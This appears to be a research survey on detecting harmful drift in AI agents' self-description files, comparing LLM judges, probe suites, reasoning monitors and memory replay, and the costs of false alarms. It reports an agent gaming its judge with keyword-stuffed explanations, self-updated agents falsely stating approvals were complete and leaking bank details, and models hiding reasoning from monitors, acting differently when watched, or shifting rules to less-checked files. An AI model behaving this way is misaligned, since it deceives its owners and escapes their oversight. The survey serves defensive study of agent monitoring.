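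There is also direct evidence that a judge does harm when it can't see the standard it is meant to apply. In a test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model revised its answers after reading a judge's criticism. Before revision, the answers met 84 per cent of the constraints. This fell to 70 per cent with a judge that hadn't seen the instruction and rose to 88 per cent with one that had. Telling the model to revise without any criticism gave 87 per cent, so the informed judge's comments added little. Access to logs matters too. In *RealClawBench* (2026), a judge of finished OpenClaw tasks agreed with people 81.5 per cent of the time when it saw the execution evidence and 31.7 per cent when it saw only the output.

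### How many bad changes a judge finds

No published study seems to have tested a judge on real self-description edits that owners had accepted or rejected. The closest, *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), tested a monthly audit of a personal repository that three AI tools edited under a shared AGENTS.md. The repository contained 47 known outdated statements, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi planted 20 more errors. Each model ran the audit three times. The table gives the average percentage found per run.

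| Model | Real stale statements | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.2 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.1 | 83.3 |

Opus handed its file reading to Haiku sub-agents, which may explain why it did worse than Sonnet on the real statements.

Repeating the audit had limited benefit because the runs tended to miss the same statements. Three Sonnet runs together found 64 per cent of the real statements, but would have found about 87 per cent if their misses had been independent. All nine runs missed the same 12 statements.

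The nine runs produced only 8 false alarms in total, and at least 93 per cent of each run's findings were correct. The study gives no false positive rate.

Seven of the nine runs caught the one planted error that altered a rule. This is encouraging, but it is only one rule, and it contradicted another document in the repository. Together, the nine runs found 30 of the 37 real statements that conflicted with another current file, but only 2 of the 5 that could be detected only from the Git history. A weakened rule in SOUL.md may conflict only with its own earlier version, which is a strong reason to show the judge the baseline.

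*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) reports a similar detection rate for skill files, which hold an agent's instructions for particular tasks. A single pass by a language model found 45 per cent of the outdated material and a plain diff found 30 per cent, both without false alarms. But in both studies, most of the errors arose because something other than the text had changed. A language model may do better at judging edits, because the diff shows it which text changed.

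In Wahi's records of about fifty rounds of prompt editing, the system's automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of these, and each of the six lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Wahi doesn't report how many approved edits did no harm, so we can't calculate the judge's error rate, but these cases show that reading an edit may not reveal how an agent will behave under it.

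*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay et al., 2026) reports that an auditor that checked memory writes reduced the share of runs with carried-over misaligned goals from 71 to 34 per cent.

### Whether judges agree with one another and with people

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, asked judges why agents had failed at memory tasks. They counted a failure as drift if the agent had the current fact in front of it but acted on an outdated or incomplete version. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

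Two passes by the same DeepSeek model over 36 failures agreed on whether each was drift with a κ of 0.67, while DeepSeek and GPT-4o agreed with a κ of only 0.37. The 0.67 is probably too high, because the two passes gave the same answer 77.8 per cent of the time, which allows a κ of at most about 0.58 on a yes-or-no question. Even so, agreement was weaker between model families than within one.

The two DeepSeek passes agreed at close to chance level on what had caused the drift, such as whether the agent had favored a more prominent fact or failed to apply a revision (κ was between 0.00 and 0.09 on the three benchmarks reported). A judge's explanation of why an agent changed therefore deserves much less trust than its finding that something changed.

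Two people also reviewed 12 of the failures, including six that the judges had disputed. The judge classified six of the 12 as drift, while the two people classified one and three. These rates are rough because the cases were few and chosen to be hard. In at least some cases, the judge had mistaken a wrongly formatted answer for an outdated one. An owner could expect similar false alarms from a judge that mistakes a change of form for a change of rule.

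Fan and colleagues could compare each answer with a known fact, but there is no equivalent for a value. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), two people from different cultural backgrounds and two models rated changes of value in 40 conversations. Agreement on Krippendorff's α, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 between the people and Gemini 3 Flash but only 0.10 between the people and GPT-5.2. Gemini's ratings were closer to one person's reading of the values (0.67) than to the other's (0.35).

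Some edits can easily be read in different ways. One ruthless character in the simulation by Ng and colleagues added the rule "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." One reader might take this as a promise of honesty and another as permission to seek power openly. A judge can't tell which reading the owner would accept unless the owner has said so, but it can still report that the rule is new and ask the owner about it.

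### Changing the judge or its instructions

An owner who switches to a newer judge may get different alarms for the same edits. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four sets of human judgements and found that no model was best on all four. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest raised accuracy on two sets and slightly lowered it on the other two. No upgrade from one MiniMax release to the next gave a reliable improvement.

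The order of the texts also mattered. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the two answers it was comparing. An owner could run the audit once with the baseline first and once with the current text first, and treat a changed verdict as unclear. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) found that judges' ratings of how well a model kept to a persona also shifted when the scale went from five points to seven. Yes-or-no questions avoid the choice of scale, but their wording can still affect the verdict.

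### An agent judging itself

The agent's own model is the most convenient judge, but it may be too lenient. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested four model families on choosing between pairs of outputs, and judges from each family favoured their own family's outputs. The effect could be smaller in an audit, where the judge decides whether to approve a single edit. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026), which describes a system for unattended agents, runs its auditor on a different model to avoid this bias.

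Asking the agent about its edit in the same conversation is a bigger problem. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code patches and computer actions. In a fresh conversation, with the patch in the user's message, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated a patch in the same reply, and to 0.92 when it rated the patch in its next reply. In one test, having a model rate code it had just written made it five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions.

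Where the patch appeared in the conversation mattered, while simply telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect. The experiments didn't cover edits to a self-description, but an agent that changes SOUL.md and then answers "is this edit safe?" is in much the same position. Having the model judge the edit in a fresh conversation takes almost no extra effort and may matter more than using a different model.

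Separation can still fail if the agent learns what the judge tends to approve. In Wahi's system, the model that wrote the edits found that a judge favoured certain keywords, and it added an opening full of them to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent got no better at finding defects. The owner can reduce this risk by hiding the judge's reasons from the agent and limiting how often the agent may resubmit a rejected edit.

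### Several judges, fixed rubrics and labelled edits

Defenders of judges have three main replies to these problems, starting with a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on a task close to the one here, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item. The models often made the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is

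effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on one item in eleven.

The panel scored 72.0 per cent on the first dataset, and its best member scored 71.8. The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because an owner wouldn't know in advance which judge was best, and a different model scored highest on a second dataset. The average member scored about 67.5 per cent on the first dataset, so a panel is safer than a judge picked at random.

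Adding a judge from another model family probably helps more than adding a second prompt. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 for models in the same family and 0.34 for models in different families. Repeated votes from one model help even less. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3 per cent with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five.

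*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* blocks a new rule only if two reviews both find a violation, which reduces false alarms but misses more bad edits. If each review catches half of the bad edits, requiring both to object catches at most half, and only a quarter if their errors are independent. Raising an alarm when either objects would catch between half and three-quarters, but would also raise more false alarms.

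Fixed rubrics seem to work best when the questions are narrow. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gave a judge an agent's original instructions and asked whether each of three rules survived in a later summary. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's answers, and their agreement with the judge (κ) was between 0.80 and 0.96, far higher than in the studies of drift and values. An owner could ask whether the current text still requires approval for every payment to a new account. That question wouldn't catch the line about the team inbox, so the audit also needs an open question about additions. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) goes further and locks a rubric into a checklist with rules for the evidence behind each score.

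Wahi spent four rounds tightening the broad rubric of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, with little improvement in its scoring. Exact agreement with the reference scores started at 46.3 per cent and never rose above that during those rounds. In the next round, Wahi made the judge write its reasoning before the score, and agreement rose from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent. On 54 items, that is five more matches than in the round before and three more than at the start, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. A calibrated model rather than a person supplied 39 of the reference scores.

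The third reply is to calibrate the judge on edits the owner has already labelled. It is the only one of the three that uses the owner's values. However, a small set of labelled edits can mislead. Wahi tuned a judge to 80 per cent agreement on 15 items, but the same prompt reached only 51.9 per cent on the full 54. Invented examples can also mislead, since Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's planted errors were much easier to find than the real ones.

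Bad edits are also hard to collect. If the owner has ten, a judge that misses a quarter of bad edits would still catch all ten about one time in 18, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The owner would also have to repeat the test whenever the judge's model or prompt changed.

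## The case for testing behaviour instead of reading the file

An owner mostly cares about what an agent does, which depends on more than its self-description. Diffs, embedding distances and judges examine only the text, so they can flag an edit that has no effect and miss a change in behaviour that happens without an edit. Behavioural testing avoids both errors by giving the agent a task and observing what it does. If an agent used to ask before paying a new account and now pays without asking, a test can show the change, whether the cause is an edited rule, a new model, a stored memory or a fault in the software that loads the file.

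With a behavioural test, the owner also doesn't have to predict how the agent will interpret new wording. A judge can point out that "should ask" is weaker than "must ask", but some models may treat the two alike, and testing the agent shows whether it still asks.

### Running a probe suite

An agent's file might include the rule "Ask the owner before you send any payment to a new account." One probe to test the rule might be an email in which a regular supplier gives new bank details and asks for £400 that day. An owner with perhaps 30 such probes would use each one as follows.

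1. Decide in advance which actions are acceptable. Here, the agent should ask the owner or hold the payment.
2. Give the probe to the approved agent 20 times, in a sandbox where payments go nowhere. Suppose it asks first in 19 of the runs.
3. Repeat this without changing anything. Suppose it now asks in 17 runs. Models choose their words partly at random, so the counts can differ even though the agent is the same.
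4. Run the probe again after an edit, a change of model or a month of use. Raise an alarm only if the result differs from the baseline by more than ordinary variation would explain.

If the agent acts acceptably in a share *p* of runs, and each set has *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between two sets is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, the standard error of the difference is 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points. A common rule is to ignore differences smaller than two standard errors, here 19 points. A fall from 19 runs to 17 is 10 points and would be ignored, but a fall to 11 is 40 points and would raise an alarm. The rule still gives a false alarm about one time in 20. With 30 probes, an owner should expect one or two false alarms at every check, and should rerun any probe that raises an alarm before doing anything else.

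### Changing the model but keeping the file

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu et al., 2026) uses this method to test what happens when an agent keeps its files but runs on a new model. The paper calls the variation between identical runs replication variance, and counts a change as drift only if it exceeds that variance and its confidence interval excludes zero.

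The framework has three ways to check an agent: its own report, an outside judge's verdict, and a program that compares its decisions with fixed answers. In the experiment, an outside judge did the scoring, but it had a list of the acceptable options for each question.

Each run had three turns. The agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then answered a multiple-choice dilemma from PACT, a benchmark of workplace rules in 12 regulated fields. Finally, it received a message that challenged its choice. Kang and colleagues ran each of 96 dilemmas five times for each of three models in each of four set-ups, for 5,760 runs in total. One set-up was an exact repeat, to measure replication variance. Another left out the agent's persona and its memories of resisting pressure.

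| Model | Promised to comply | Complied under pressure | Difference on an exact repeat | Effect of persona and memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 93.8% | 0.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 97.1% | 0.8 points | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 94.5% | 0.2 points | +1.2 points |

Every run produced a promise of strong compliance, whichever model was used, so an owner who only asked the agent about its rules would have found no difference between the models. Under pressure, Gemma's compliance rate was 3.3 points higher than GLM's and 2.5 points higher than DeepSeek's, and both differences count as drift. The evidence for the second difference is weak because its confidence interval starts at 0.1 and the researchers did not correct for testing several pairs. GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, which is within normal variation, so an owner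 could have swapped one for the other without a measurable change in compliance.

The last column shows that changing the file may not change the agent's behaviour. Removing the persona and memories made no significant difference to GLM or DeepSeek, although any comparison of the file with a baseline would have flagged the removal as an emergency. Of the three models, Gemma complied least often without the persona and memories and most often with them. The small effects may be partly because the task prompt still contained the relevant workplace rules, so the persona mostly repeated that rules matter. Removing a self-description that held the only copy of a rule would probably have a larger effect.

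Kang and colleagues also added a note telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not. The note had no significant effect on any model.

### Hashing the answers

*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) proposes a more compact test for soul.py, an open-source program that stores an agent's identity in SOUL.md and its history in MEMORY.md. The agent answers a fixed set of probes, and software computes one hash from all the answers. The software then counts the positions at which this hash differs from the baseline hash (the Hamming distance) and raises an alarm if the count is above a threshold.

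An ordinary hash can't show how much an agent has changed, because changing one word alters about half the hash's bits, as many as a complete change of character would. A healthy agent's answers also vary a great deal. In *Measuring What Persists*, an agent with a detailed identity text was asked for a status update 200 times and gave 55 different openings, based on the first ten tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer.

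The method could tolerate ordinary variation if the software hashed decisions instead of wording. Suppose it ran each of 30 probes 20 times and recorded a 1 if the agent usually asked the owner and a 0 if it usually didn't. A Hamming distance of 3 between two of these 30-digit codes would mean the agent's usual decision had changed on three probes. But if the agent went from asking 95 per cent of the time to 60 per cent, the digit would still be 1, so the owner would do better to keep the percentages.

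Menon defines continuity by comparing the full range of an agent's likely responses at two times. This would require repeated answers to each probe, but the proposed algorithm collects only one. The soul.py release does not include the hash check, and Menon presents no test of it.

*Measuring What Persists* suggests a check that uses even less compute, with only two calls to the model. It asks two questions about identity and raises an alarm if either answer doesn't start with "I". In one experiment, the agent began both answers that way in all 50 samples, while the bare model always began with "This". But with the standard wording of the same two questions, the agent with its full identity text began its answer to one of them with "This" 70 per cent of the time, so the check would have raised false alarms at most visits.

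The paper also describes a false discovery. The agent's answers seemed to change as its conversation grew longer, but the researcher had lengthened the conversation by repeating the same block of text. With varied text, the answers showed no such change up to 150,000 tokens. An owner who compares a fresh agent with one that has been working for hours could make a similar mistake.

### When the model stops receiving the file

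In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, replied to its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. Nobody had edited the persona files. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the problem to the surrounding software, which supplied the persona to the model on the first turn of a session but not when the session resumed. In a two-turn test, the prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while the conversation history stayed intact.

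Fraile Navarro calls the result latent identity reversion, because the agent falls back to the model's default identity and may not show it. The main experiment reproduced the fault in 40 sessions and kept the persona in place in 20 controls. Each session had 1 to 15 scheduled wake-ups before a person wrote to the agent. In 37 of the 40 sessions, the agent showed at least one sign of failure, such as treating Paul as a third party or failing to recognise that a person was writing. No signs appeared in the controls. The number of wake-ups made little difference to the failure rate.

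An agent could have the problem and still talk normally. When a lively exchange with a person replaced the wake-ups, none of 20 agents visibly lost the persona. When the user objected to being ignored, 13 of the 37 failed agents went back to talking normally. In follow-up tests, Fraile Navarro asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 controls. These counts use a classification adopted after coders disagreed about the original one, which also showed a large difference, with 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

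This is strong evidence that an unchanged file doesn't guarantee an unchanged agent, at least for one model and one way of running it. It is weaker evidence for behavioural testing. An owner could have found the fault by comparing the approved text with the prompt the model received, which is how Fraile Navarro confirmed it. A test suite that opened a new session for each probe would have missed the fault, because Paul's persona was present on the first turn of every session. The study also measured only which identity the agent claimed, not whether it still followed Paul's rules.

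### Probing a copy of a live session

Testing an agent in the middle of its work may change what it does next. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by copying the session at a chosen point, asking the probe question in the copy and then deleting the copy. The agent continues the original session with no memory of the test.

They collected 57 long working sessions from 29 donors who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Their 25 probes ask about identity, experience, preferences, relationships and the agent's view of itself as a coder. The main results use the five in the last group. A judge rates from 0 to 3 how well each answer keeps to the model's usual assistant manner. A second copy replaces the real session with meaningless filler of the same length, and

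drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

A positive gap means the real work, and not just the length of the conversation, moved the agent away from its usual manner. For example, after the filler Claude said it had no preferences, but after a long coding session it named Python as its favourite language.

Across 12 points in one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. The shift appeared early, did not grow steadily, and persisted after the automatic summaries that agents make when a conversation gets too long. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

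The size of the shift depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.165 with the main judge, but among judges from five model families, some gave a positive average and others a negative one. Ding and colleagues also counted features such as hedging phrases and stated preferences, without using a judge, and found the same broad change in the representative session. The change therefore seems real, but an owner couldn't expect an alarm set at 0.30 for one judge to work with another.

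The 23 models also continued a transcript that Claude had produced, so the comparison doesn't show how far each would drift in its own sessions. Many owners wouldn't care whether their coding agent likes Python, but they might care about a more practical test in which the agent had to give one command with no introduction. Four Anthropic models broke that instruction more often after the real session, while models from other companies mostly followed it.

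### Agents that update themselves

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether useful updates can make an agent less safe later. The agents were personal assistants to a fictional woman, Alice Chen, with 89 linked files of emails, bank records, health details and other data. An agent could update one of three things: its instruction files, its procedures for handling memory, or its tools and skills.

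The benchmark has 48 task sequences, one for each combination of the three kinds of update, four areas of life and four kinds of harm. Each sequence has five ordinary tasks that encourage the agent to update itself, followed by five safety tests during which it can't. A paired agent on the same model takes the same tests but never updates itself. With three models, this gave 720 safety tests for each type of agent.

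The self-updating agents failed 316 of these tests (43.9 per cent), and their partners failed none. The self-updating agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2 per cent against 35.7. The failure rate varied with what the agent could update. The right-hand column gives the results of a monitor, described below, that the researchers tested on one of the models.

| What the agent could update | Failed safety tests | Harmful outputs caught by the monitor |
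|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | 93 of 240 (38.8%) | 90.0% |
| Memory handling | 89 of 240 (37.1%) | 88.9% |
| Tools and skills | 134 of 240 (55.8%) | 54.8% |

The researchers searched for failures, so these results don't estimate how often self-updating agents go wrong. They kept only safety tests that the paired agent had passed at the start. A program then rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that the updating agent failed and the paired agent passed. This search largely explains the paired agents' perfect record.

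A fairer comparison counts every version of a test that the program tried. Out of 3,435 attempts each, the self-updating agents failed 1,105 (32.2 per cent) and their partners failed 833 (24.3 per cent). Both failed on 591 versions, only the updating agent on 514, and only its partner on 242. This comparison probably still exaggerates the difference, because the program was rewriting tests to widen it, but the updates seem to have done some harm.

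A judge also had to link each failure to an earlier update. One agent added the line "Approval needed → Assume standard delegation thresholds, note authority source" to its instructions. When later asked to tell a vendor that a contract was still pending, it wrote that internal approvals were complete. An owner reading the diff might well have stopped that edit. Another agent wrote a reasonable-sounding rule to include full member and group numbers on every insurance or benefits form. It later put those numbers, along with bank details, in a note to a friend about dinner.

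The test message in the dinner example asked for the numbers and bank details, so an owner might say that the updated agent had done as it was told, even though the paired agent withheld them. The link to a particular line is the judge's opinion. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the pairing shows only the combined effect of all the updates. To prove that one line caused a failure, they would need an agent that differed in that line alone.

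### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check it for problems without waiting for a scheduled test. Das and colleagues built such a monitor using 480 reasoning traces from Kimi K2.5. A second model, GPT 5.6 Sol, labelled each step, noting details such as where private information came up and whether the agent later dropped it from its plan. The self-updating agents kept an unsupported claim in 69.6 per cent of traces, compared with 43.3 per cent for their partners.

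A statistical classifier looks for risky patterns in these labels. If it finds one, GPT 5.6 Sol reads the passage and estimates whether the risk is still present in the agent's final plan. The monitor flags a trace only if both scores are high enough. On traces held back for testing, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9 per cent) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7 per cent).

The 90 per cent detection rate for instruction files, the category closest to a self-description, is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only ten outputs, of which the monitor caught nine. No other counts fit the published percentages and totals. The monitor did worst with tools and skills, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. For example, one agent had written a tool that hid private details only when asked.

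The monitor also needs readable reasoning. Grok 4.3's developer encrypts it, so the researchers left that model out. GPT 5.6 Luna provides only summaries of its reasoning. In those summaries, the share of unresolved risks was slightly lower for the self-updating agents than for their partners, the opposite of the result with Kimi.

Access may not be enough for much longer. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving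 specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as one of several ways oversight is weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes came faster than they had expected. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue, because their research at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with better basic training can do more reasoning without writing it down.

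A monitor like the one in SEABench would therefore have less evidence to use on newer models, and a clean trace would be weaker evidence that the agent is safe. Deciding to put an insurance number in an email takes far less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model might never need to write that decision down. The monitor's alarms would still be useful, but the owner would also have to check what the agent did.

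### Replaying a task with one memory neutralised

When a test shows that an agent's behaviour has changed, the owner still has to find the cause. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for it by replaying tasks, as MemAudit does, but rewrites each memory instead of removing it. In its example, an agent retrieves five memories while booking a flight. One looks suspicious but has no effect, while another looks routine but contains an instruction that makes the agent send the payment details to an attacker. Only replaying the task without that instruction prevents the theft.

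In practice, the method saves the agent's state just before an action and lets it finish the task normally. It then restores that state, has a language model rewrite one memory to remove any harmful instruction while keeping its ordinary facts, and runs the rest of the task again. It compares the two runs in four ways:

- whether the agent's next action changed
- whether a successful attack disappeared
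- whether a broken rule was no longer broken
- whether a failed task now succeeded

The researchers repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result for each measure.

Every memory needs its own replay, which is too slow for an agent at work. Pan and colleagues therefore use the replays to train a smaller model, the detector, to estimate the result before the agent acts. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless memories, the detector found 55 to 73 per cent of the harmful ones on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5, given examples and asked to rank the memories, found 40 to 56 per cent. The detector did much worse without a record of the agent's earlier actions, which suggests that a memory's effect depends heavily on when the agent uses it.

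These tests used memories that attackers had planted rather than lines in a self-description, but an owner could try the same kind of replay on an edited SOUL.md. Testing each line of a 50-line file three times would take 150 replays of every task, while testing only the two lines that a diff shows as changed would take six. Replays could still miss a harmful line if another line had the same effect, because the agent would behave badly with either one removed.

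### Reading traits inside the model

Researchers can use persona vectors to look for changes before the agent acts on them. As a model processes text, it produces internal numbers called activations. Researchers average these while the model displays a trait, such as flattery, and again while it doesn't. The difference between the two averages is a vector that points in the direction of the trait. Software can then measure how strongly the model's activations align with that vector during later work, and researchers can shift the activations along it to strengthen or weaken the trait.

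Measuring traits inside the model could reveal a growing tendency to flatter before it appeared in any answer. But the owner has to choose the traits in advance and needs access to the model's internals, which rules out closed models such as Claude. The internal measure may also disagree with behaviour. When Ding and colleagues pushed a model along one internal direction, its score for keeping to its usual manner did not recover. Another direction might work better, but an owner would need to check any direction against what the agent does.

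### What a test suite costs and what it misses

Comparing two versions of a file costs almost nothing, but testing behaviour with 30 probes, each run 20 times, takes 600 runs per check, and some of these may involve several steps with tools. Weekly checks would take more than 31,000 runs a year, not counting reruns of doubtful results. Detecting slow drift takes even more runs because the differences are smaller. An owner could save money by running the full suite only after an edit or a change of model and using a few probes in between.

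A test suite can also miss the value that changed. Probes about payments would not have revealed that MJ Rathbun had become more willing to attack its critics. Writing one probe for each approved rule helps, but it misses anything the agent adds later, such as a new rule about the team inbox. The choice of probes also affects the size of the measured shift. In *ContextEcho*, 22 of the 23 models showed a smaller shift on the full set of 25 probes than on the five about coding.

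A change in behaviour isn't necessarily unwanted. SEABench's self-updating agents completed more tasks than their partners, so a test of task completion would have flagged an improvement. Probes with acceptable answers fixed in advance avoid such false alarms for clear rules, but not for matters of taste such as tone.

Finally, an agent may recognise the test. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. Many probes are easy to spot. *ContextEcho*'s probes begin by telling the agent to set its coding work aside for an unrelated question, and an invented supplier's request for an urgent bank transfer may look just as artificial. Owners can make probes less obvious by replaying real tasks from the agent's past with one detail changed. They should also run the probes on copies of the agent and delete the copies afterwards, because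 a persistent agent could save the test in its memory and recognise it next time.

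## What false alarms cost

Version history raises no alarms, and comparing a self-description with its approved baseline raises one for every edit. The owner can get almost any number in between by moving the threshold on embedding distance, a judge or a set of probes. How many alarms to accept depends on how rare bad edits are, how much harm a missed one could do, and whether the owner will still read the alarms carefully after the first few dozen.

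### When most alarms are false

Suppose an agent makes 100 edits to its self-description and its owner would reject 2 of them. A noisier detector catches 81.5 per cent of bad edits and wrongly flags 11.8 per cent of good ones. On average it raises 0.815 × 2 = 1.6 true alarms and 0.118 × 98 = 11.6 false ones, so about 12 per cent of its 13 alarms are real. A quieter detector catches 72.8 per cent of bad edits and wrongly flags 5.9 per cent of good ones. On average it raises about 7 alarms, of which about 1.5 (20 per cent) are real.

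*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) reports both pairs of rates. They were measured on records of agents' actions, not on edits to self-descriptions, so they are only a stand-in here. The rates can also vary a lot between sets of runs. On a different set, the quieter detector wrongly flagged 24.2 per cent of the safe runs.

The picture changes if 20 of the 100 edits are bad, as they might be while an attacker is feeding text to the agent.

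| Bad edits in 100 | Detector | Alarms | Real alarms | Share real | Bad edits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Noisier | 13.2 | 1.6 | 12% | 0.4 |
| 2 | Quieter | 7.2 | 1.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 20 | Noisier | 25.7 | 16.3 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 20 | Quieter | 19.3 | 14.6 | 76% | 5.4 |

If 2 in 100 edits are bad, the owner reads about 33 extra false alarms for each extra bad edit the noisier detector catches. If 20 in 100 are bad, the owner reads fewer than three.

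Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that when attacks are rare, the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance. The same is true here. If the noisier detector caught every bad edit, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only from 12 to 15 per cent. If it caught no more bad edits than it does now, its false positive rate would have to fall from 11.8 to about 1.7 per cent for half its alarms to be real.

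An owner's workload depends on how often the agent edits its files as well as on these percentages. An agent that edits its self-description 200 times a year would set off the noisier detector about 26 times, or once every two weeks. Checking those alarms at two minutes each would take less than an hour a year. But the agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment edited their text files about 11 times a day. At that rate, a detector covering every file would raise about 530 alarms a year.

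### Costs beyond the owner's time

For one agent and one short file, then, false alarms take up little of the owner's time. At the scale of a company's security team, the time they take becomes a serious problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent were true attacks. Another 49 per cent correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. An alert about a good edit to a self-description is similar, because the detector correctly flags a change that the owner is happy with.

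A false alarm does more harm if the software also blocks or reverses the edit. The noisier detector would stop about 12 of the 98 good edits, and the agent might then repeat the mistakes those edits were meant to prevent. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, an instruction to wait for approval stopped nearly all legitimate edits.

An agent that keeps having edits rejected may also stop proposing them, especially if it records the rejections in its memory. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. An agent that can't add a rule to SOUL.md might also write it in MEMORY.md, where fewer checks apply. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another approach after a user denies a permission request.

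### Alarms that people wave through

The most worrying cost is that the owner stops reading the alerts. The best evidence comes from coding agents that ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything.

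Most commands are safe, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. To test how carefully people read, Anthropic had a research vendor swap one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

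Fatigue seems to explain the drop from 17 to 5 per cent, but it can't explain why about 83 per cent of testers missed the command early on. Sending fewer alarms would therefore solve only part of the problem. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic was arguing for its classifier. An owner reading about their own agent's payment rules would probably do better, though nobody has shown by how much.

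Some of those misses may come from requests that are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a request that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In another 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. A diff of a self-description is easier to understand than a command because it shows the change in plain language.

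Cutting the number of requests doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money, which cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. The share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group, and its members had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, so the smaller number of requests may not be the cause.

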